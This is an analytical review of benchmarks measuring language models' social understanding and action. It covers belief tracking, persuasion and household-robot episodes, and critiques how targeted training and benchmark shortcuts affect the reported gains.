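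| Judging how certain someone is | Mentalizing | 46.2% | 47.8 |
| Recognising social norms | Social norms | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| Tracking two people's mental states | Mentalizing | 53.0% | 50.0 |

The last column separates shared weaknesses from individual ones. On reasoning from beliefs and desires to actions, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 52.2%, and the worst was 15 points behind. The models may all lack this ability, or the questions may have debatable answer keys. *ZenGen* gives no human scores in its evaluation of the models, so it is hard to tell which. On tracking two people's mental states, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.6% and the weakest model scored 28.6%. Only some models have this weakness, so a developer would need to test their own model before trying to fix it.

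One of the hardest tasks, recognising what a remark takes for granted, is classed as strategic navigation rather than mentalizing, but it requires working out what the speaker believes. For example, someone who asks "Has Maria stopped smoking?" believes that Maria used to smoke. Models therefore seem to have trouble with beliefs in more than one dimension.

The team preferred rewritten items that models got wrong, which may also have made belief tasks look unusually hard. Scores on the 1,704 original items alone would help settle this.

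In one comparison, *ZenGen* gives the four question formats equal weight and reports error rates for six abilities across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Understanding desires had the highest error rate, at 55.9%, and understanding emotions had the lowest, at 37.7%.

### SocialArena: complaints about behaviour

Wang and colleagues compared 15 models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 came top with similar ratings, and Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B came bottom. To find out what the annotators criticised, they extracted 51,203 judgements from the annotators' comments and sorted them under 100 criteria. Six of the ten most frequent criteria concern behaviour, such as whether a reply calms a conflict or gets a matter settled. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations much better than they act in them.

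The count of six in ten is weak support for this. Of the 100 criteria, 60 concern behaviour, 21 mental states and 19 role-playing, so ten criteria chosen at random would include six about behaviour on average. How often annotators mention a criterion also doesn't measure how badly models do on it. The share of comments that are negative is a better measure. Comments on behaviour and mental states are mostly negative, while those on role-playing are fairly balanced.

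The way annotators worked gives the conclusion some support. Eight of their nine judgements on each pair of outputs were about the characters' thoughts and only one was about the reply. Most of the criteria drawn from their comments still concern behaviour, so they evidently had a lot to say about it. However, the distinction between the two categories is unclear. "Whether hearts are genuinely soothed" counts as reasoning about mental states, while identifying risks and showing sound logical reasoning count as behaviour.

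The scenes also make complaints about behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues kept a realistic scene only if something was at stake, the character was under pressure to respond at once, and leaving was not easy. The models had to reply in one to three sentences. Few people could settle an inheritance dispute in three sentences. SocialArena has no human replies, so it is unclear whether annotators would have criticised people less.

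The finding that model rankings change with the type of scene is better supported. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each type and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. They also split the data for each type into random halves to see how much a ranking changes by chance.

For conflicts, friendships, strangers, families, romance, role-playing games and scenes between a superior and a subordinate, the rankings from the two halves agreed well with each other but poorly with the rankings for other types. Chance alone would have lowered agreement in both comparisons. A company building a romantic companion could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall ranking. The rankings for workplaces, neighbours and business closely resembled the one for conflicts, probably because many of those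 scenes also contain a conflict.

### Is understanding or acting the weaker side?

On NICE, whether models are weaker at understanding social situations or at acting in them depends on a single dimension, communication. The models averaged 80% on the two dimensions of social cognition and 74% on the four dimensions of social interaction, but the interaction average rises to 84% without communication. People also scored lower on interaction (70%) than on cognition (74%), so the models' lead over them is about the same on both.

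Models' higher scores on strategic navigation in SoMBench are poor evidence that they act better than they understand. Many of the strategic questions test whether a model can work out what someone means, whether someone is lying or how a conflict will develop, without requiring it to act. SocialArena does require models to act, and its judges consider the likely effect on the relationship as well as the choice of words.

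*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides on the same real conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster gives a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. For each of 200 posts, the researchers took one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't.

In the test of understanding, a model read the post and one reply, and had to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intention in the next message. Each question had four options. In the test of action, the model had to identify which of the two replies had changed the poster's mind.

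| Share correct | Belief | Emotion | Intention | Choosing the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without extended reasoning | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 39.8% | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Average of three people | 70.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Best person on each task | 85.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |

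Sonnet looks much weaker at action than at belief when measured against a perfect score, but about equally strong at both when measured against the average person. It covered 77% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on belief, but only 43% on choosing the reply. It beat the average person by 13 points on belief and 11.5 on choosing the reply. Choosing the reply is hard because a poster's change of mind depends on much that a reader can't see.

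The human scores are only a rough guide. The three people each judged 20 pairs of replies, so one pair was worth five points, and Qwen's one-point lead over the best of them is not meaningful. Successful replies were 56% longer on average, which would help a model that preferred long ones. When Zamani and colleagues removed the posts whose replies differed most in length, every model's score fell slightly, but their order stayed much the same.

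### Results for newer models

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than any model in the profiles from NICE, SoMBench and SocialArena. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both, but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The model controls a robot in a simulated household, where it talks to residents, fetches things and has to remember what happened earlier in the week. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes.

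Kim and colleagues recorded whether the robot succeeded, whether it tried to do something appropriate (as judged by an LLM), and what share of its commands worked. The figures below are averages over all episodes.

| Model | Episodes passed | Appropriate response attempted | Commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 86% | 89% |
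| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5% | 68% | 84% |

Kimi passed more episodes than Qwen even though fewer of its commands worked, so choosing an appropriate response seems to matter more here than carrying it out. Gemini is a partial exception, because it had the most reliable commands but only the sixth-best result of the models tested. "Appropriate response attempted" combines understanding with choosing what to do, so it can't show which of the two failed.

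The score for commands depends heavily on the software that connects the model to the robot. With a minimal version of that software, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the household episodes. With better tools, a searchable memory and clearer instructions, it passed 79.5%. Before these improvements, it often wrote a reply as plain text instead of using the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing. An error profile based on those earlier runs would have shown a serious weakness in social action, even though the problem was mostly that the model failed to use the controls.

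Kim and colleagues also report scores for 15 social skills, averaged over six models that include GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Theory of mind came 14th, with 66.1%. In a typical episode, one resident throws away a rotten apple while another is out, and the one who was out later asks the robot to fetch it. The robot has to realise that she doesn't know the apple is gone, and tell her. Remembering facts about people came fourth, with 87.4%, so recalling what had happened was probably not the models' main difficulty.

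Each skill has only about 30 episodes, so any one model's score has a wide margin of error. Models' theory of mind scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%, so the average describes few of them well. There are no human scores for comparison.

### Findings that recur

Models have trouble distinguishing what different people know or want. This shows in SoMBench's belief tasks and in LUDIUS, where all the leading models did worst on the set of episodes with several people. Kim and colleagues wrote that set because early tests had suggested the weakness, so its difficulty is partly deliberate. But in the ordinary household episodes, models also scored lower on the five skills that set emphasises (68.2%) than on the other ten (81.6%). The gap varied widely across models, at 6.6 points for Fable 5.2 and 34.1 for Qwen3.8-27B.

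The other results don't contradict this. Models do well on PerSo's belief questions, but those are about only one person, who has just explained their opinion at length. On NICE, models match people on social understanding, a dimension that covers needs and feelings as well as beliefs. Wu and colleagues also found a sharp drop at interpretation when they audited reasoning traces, although the items were chosen because they required theory of mind.

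The models' ranking also changes with the task. SocialArena provides the best evidence of this, because its comparison of random halves allows for chance. In PerSo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of three DeepSeek models at predicting beliefs, emotions and intentions, but the worst at choosing the persuasive reply. In LUDIUS, GPT-6 Astra led overall, but it passed 78% of the safety episodes while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86%. With 100 safety episodes, that reversal could easily be chance.

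Models are not consistently weak at understanding emotions across benchmarks. Emotional utilisation is their best dimension on NICE, and emotion was the easiest of the six abilities that *ZenGen* compared. But in PerSo, emotion was the hardest of the three mental states for every model. PerSo asks models to predict what a particular stranger will feel, and the answer is often debatable. Even after reading the poster's actual message, any two of the three annotators chose the same emotion only 70–75% of the time.

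Results for communication also differ. Models struggled with NICE's questions, which are mainly about expressing oneself, and with SoMBench's questions about what a remark takes for granted. But in LUDIUS, models averaged about 88% on inferring what a speaker means, one of their three best skills. For example, the robot had to understand that "It's arctic here" was a request to turn on the heating. The newer models may be better at this, or indirect requests may be easier to recognise than hidden assumptions. Running the models from LUDIUS on SoMBench's communication items would help show which.

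## Testing a diagnosis by training the weak facet

Training a model can test a diagnosis more directly than correlations can. Suppose a benchmark indicates that a model is bad at tracking beliefs but good at reading emotions. If these are separate abilities and the diagnosis is right, training on belief tasks should raise the belief score more than the emotion score, and more than the same amount of general training would. The gain should also appear on new items and in other answer formats. If training on belief tasks raises both scores equally, the two facets may be one ability, or the model may have learned something general, such as reading the question carefully.

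### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment trains three copies of one model, the first on belief items, the second on emotion items, and the third on an equal number of mixed social items chosen without regard to the diagnosis. It then gives all three the same new tests. The table shows invented gains, in percentage points.

| Training | Gain on beliefs | Gain on emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief items | 15 | 5 |
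| Emotion items | 5 | 13 |
| Mixed items | 9 | 9 |

Without the third copy, belief training would seem to deserve credit for all 15 points, although mixed practice alone brings nine. The part that is specific to beliefs is the advantage over mixed practice on beliefs, minus the same difference on emotions:

specific effect = (15 − 9) − (5 − 9) = 10 points

This combines four scores, so it is noisier than a comparison of two models. If the two trained models disagree on 20% of the items, reliably detecting a ten-point specific effect takes about 310 items per facet. SoMBench task types average 49 items. The test items should also come from different writers than the training items, or the model may just learn the writers' habits.

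### ZenGen's training loop

*ZenGen* describes a loop that turns a diagnosis into training examples:

1. The current model answers a pool of items labelled by ability, several times each. Some items imitate the style of existing benchmarks but don't reuse their questions.
2. A program groups the failures by ability and gives more attention to abilities with higher error rates.
3. A stronger "teacher" model reads a batch of failures on one ability and reports what they have in common.
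4. Teacher models write new examples that share this deficiency but have different settings.
5. The model being trained tries each new example several times. The team repairs or drops examples that it always gets right, that have no clear answer, or that it can solve with the story or question removed.

One diagnosis was that the model linked success with happiness even when a character had unusual preferences. The loop might produce a new story rather than reword a failed item, such as one about a man who is relieved to miss a promotion because it would have meant moving abroad.

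Training has two stages. Stage 1 covers beliefs, desires, intentions, perspective, empathy, communication and knowledge. The model first learns to imitate written reasoning. It then produces its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded ones more likely. Stage 2 repeats both steps for emotions, negotiation, deception, norms and similar abilities, and adds rewards based on a checklist for each item and guidance from a teacher on the model's own wording.

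### ZenGen's results

The team trained four Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how many points each model gained after both stages, compared with its untrained version.

| Benchmark | 8B | 14B | 27B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench | 15.6 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 11.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| FANToM | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| SoMBench | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
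| ToMBench | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The 27B model's final average was 79.8%, higher than GPT-5.5's 78.4%. Gains on SoMBench were modest, even though the training examples followed its categories. The models don't seem to have just learned to handle those categories, but the loop also seems to have left most of the diagnosed weaknesses in place.

*ZenGen* reports gains for 17 broad groups of abilities. In Stage 1, the 8B model rose from 71.0% to 78.1% on beliefs, and the 32B model from 57.4% to 65.3% on knowledge. Scores on desire, perspective and communication improved less, although Stage 1 targeted them too. In Stage 2, the 8B model rose from 61.8% to 69.5% on emotion, but the 32B model fell from 64.4% to 62.4% on negotiation.

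Comparing the two stages gives the best evidence of a specific effect. Hi-ToM's nested beliefs are a target of Stage 1, and EmoBench's questions about emotions are mainly a target of Stage 2.

| Model | Hi-ToM, Stage 1 | EmoBench, Stage 1 | Hi-ToM, Stage 2 | EmoBench, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +12.8 | +3.1 | −1.0 | +12.5 |
| 14B | +8.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +9.6 |
| 27B | +5.8 | +6.3 | −0.9 | +4.0 |
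| 32B | +4.1 | +11.0 | +2.0 | +3.6 |

The two smaller models improved mostly on the skills each stage targeted, as expected if the diagnosis was correct. By contrast, the 32B model made three quarters of its EmoBench gain in Stage 1, which included empathy but not the more detailed work on emotions. Stage 2 also always followed Stage 1, so Hi-ToM scores may have levelled off because the easy gains were already gone. Reversing the stages would help to settle this.

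The study's main omission is a comparison model trained on the same number of examples, chosen without the diagnosis. Both stages copy reasoning from stronger models, which might raise scores whatever the examples were about. Most of the training examples consist of a story, a question and answer options, and the team converted all four public benchmarks to multiple choice, so practice with the format might also raise scores. The results show that the training as a whole improves scores on these tests, but not how much the diagnosis contributed.

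### Social-R1: rewarding each step

Wu and colleagues targeted steps of reasoning instead of facets. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 difficult multiple-choice questions from their own benchmark, ToMBench-Hard, and rewarded more than the final answer. A structure reward checks that the reasoning follows the four steps from noticing cues to choosing a response, in order. A content reward checks whether those steps are correct, and a length reward penalises repetition and traces that are too short or too long. Leaving out the weights, the total is:

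reward = format × (answer + structure + content) × length

Because of the multiplication, a correct answer earns little if the reasoning before it is very repetitive. The answer counts most early in training, and the reasoning steps count more later. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks, including scores for versions trained with one reward removed.

| Version | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
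| Untrained | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Only the final answer rewarded | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| No content reward | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| No structure reward | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| No length reward | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| All rewards | 68.8% | 72.7% |

Rewarding only the final answer produced about half of the 4B model's gain and four fifths of the 8B model's. Most of the 8B model's remaining gain came from higher scores on Hi-ToM and the 100 test questions of ToMBench-Hard.

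The published figures contain apparent errors, so it is harder to tell which reward matters most. On ToMBench-Hard, the 4B model without the content reward has a lower overall score than the full version, but its scores by ability imply more correct answers (64 versus 58). On ToMBench, the 4B and 8B models without the structure reward have identical scores on all six abilities, which looks like a copying mistake.

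The abilities that got more practice didn't always improve more. Belief questions make up 23% of ToMBench-Hard and knowledge questions 12%, yet the fully trained 8B model's ToMBench score rose from 26.6% to 58.5% on knowledge and fell from 79.8% to 77.8% on beliefs. Knowledge had the most room to improve, but adding more belief questions might not have improved the model's grasp of beliefs.

On SimpleToM, the 8B model's score for judging whether someone acted reasonably rose from 33.7% to 99.5% after training, and rewarding only the final answer raised it to 98.6%. In the story about the mouldy crisps, buying them is reasonable because Mary doesn't know about the mould. If all the stories have this pattern, a model that calls every action reasonable would get a perfect score. Testing the model on matching stories in which the character does know about the problem would show whether it learned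 more than to give that answer every time.

Evidence about the reasoning steps is limited. In the human audit of 80 reasoning traces, removing the content reward lowered the share with a correct interpretation from 77.5% to 71.3%, a difference of five traces. The fully trained model also mentioned the answer options much less early in its reasoning, but the structure reward penalises such early mentions.

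These comparisons change the rewards but keep the training questions the same, so they test how to train a model, not whether the diagnosis identified the right thing to train.

### SOTOPIA-RL: rewarding one social score at a time

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, came closer to the ideal experiment, although they were looking for a better training method and not testing a diagnosis. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in the SOTOPIA role-plays, where a conversation's final score doesn't show which remarks helped. GPT-4o therefore read each finished conversation and rated every remark's contribution from 0 to 1:

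reward for a remark = score for the conversation × contribution of the remark

If a conversation scored 8 on its goal and a remark's contribution was rated 0.5, the remark's reward was 4. A second model then learned to predict these rewards from only the conversation so far, since the rest doesn't exist yet when the trained model speaks. The final goal score was 7.81 when GPT-4o read each whole conversation before rating contributions, but 6.69 when the ratings were based on only the earlier part.

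The full method averages rewards for the goal, the relationship and knowledge gained. Yu and colleagues also trained separate versions on a single score each, which almost matches the crossed design of the ideal experiment. The table shows changes from the model's scores before reinforcement learning.

| Score rewarded | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | +1.12 | +1.55 | +0.48 |
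| Knowledge | +0.07 | +2.69 | +0.17 |
| Goal | 0.00 | +1.57 | +0.45 |
| Believability | +0.17 | +1.19 | +0.17 |
| Relationship, knowledge and goal | +0.92 | +2.16 | +1.05 |

Of the single rewards, only the relationship reward clearly improved the relationship score, so that effect looks specific. The knowledge score rose by more than a point under every reward. Its rise under the believability reward gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain was general, and rewarding knowledge itself added another 1.5 points. Rewarding relationships raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal did, so the goal reward shows no specific effect.

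Because these scores also depend on the partner, the results don't establish separate abilities. GPT-4o supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The improvement held with other partners and LLM judges, but it was smaller in human ratings. GPT-4o gave the version trained on the goal alone a goal score of 7.21 and the full method 7.81, while human raters gave them 5.80 and 5.89. People may therefore see little benefit from rewarding several scores at once.

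### When scores rise but the ability does not

Training on a benchmark's categories can teach a model patterns in the benchmark's questions instead of the ability they are meant to measure. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on ExploreToM, a set of theory-of-mind stories in which they had found shortcuts. Its score on new ExploreToM questions rose from 62% to about 95% with each of three training methods. Its score on Hi-ToM, another theory-of-mind benchmark, fell from 43.6% to about 35%, so a developer who tested only on ExploreToM would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was nearly fixed.

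Changing the question format can expose the same problem. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model on each of the seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Training on FANToM's two-option questions raised accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. When the models had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, the best of the seven scored 45.9%, barely above the untrained model's 43.0%. On OpenToM, which none of them had trained on, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

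Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models struggle to learn a general theory of mind this way. But Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in all three training sets. When they trained a model of the same size on data without detected shortcuts, its gains carried over to other datasets. The poor generalization may therefore be due more to the training data than to the size of the model.

The scores on Hi-ToM support this explanation. After training on first- to third-order beliefs, Sarangi and Salam's model scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which should be harder. Always naming where the object was when the first person left would produce this pattern, because that rule works best on the higher orders.

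It is less clear whether this affects ZenGen. Its 8B model scored 88.8% on first-order questions and 65.8% on fourth-order ones after Stage 1, so it wasn't consistently following the rule. But its gains were much larger on the higher orders, and the 32B model got worse on first-order questions while improving on fourth-order ones. ZenGen's shortcut filter would probably miss this rule, because it removes either the story or the question, and the rule depends on both.

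Rewards from an LLM judge create similar risks. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model play both sides of SOTOPIA conversations and rewarded it at the end of each one. The model improved more on unrewarded qualities, such as seeking compromise, than on the rewarded scores. Measuring unrewarded qualities is the right kind of test, but a version of GPT-5 judged both and may have scored the model's new style higher for its own sake. Because the reward came only at the end, it also reinforced bad remarks in conversations that finished well. Jiang and colleagues saw models repeat their instructions and mix languages, and had to check each remark separately and stop training early.

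A useful first check for ZenGen would be to compare the models' scores on SoMBench's open-ended questions before and after training. If the models improve only on multiple-choice questions, the training probably improved their test-taking more than their social understanding.
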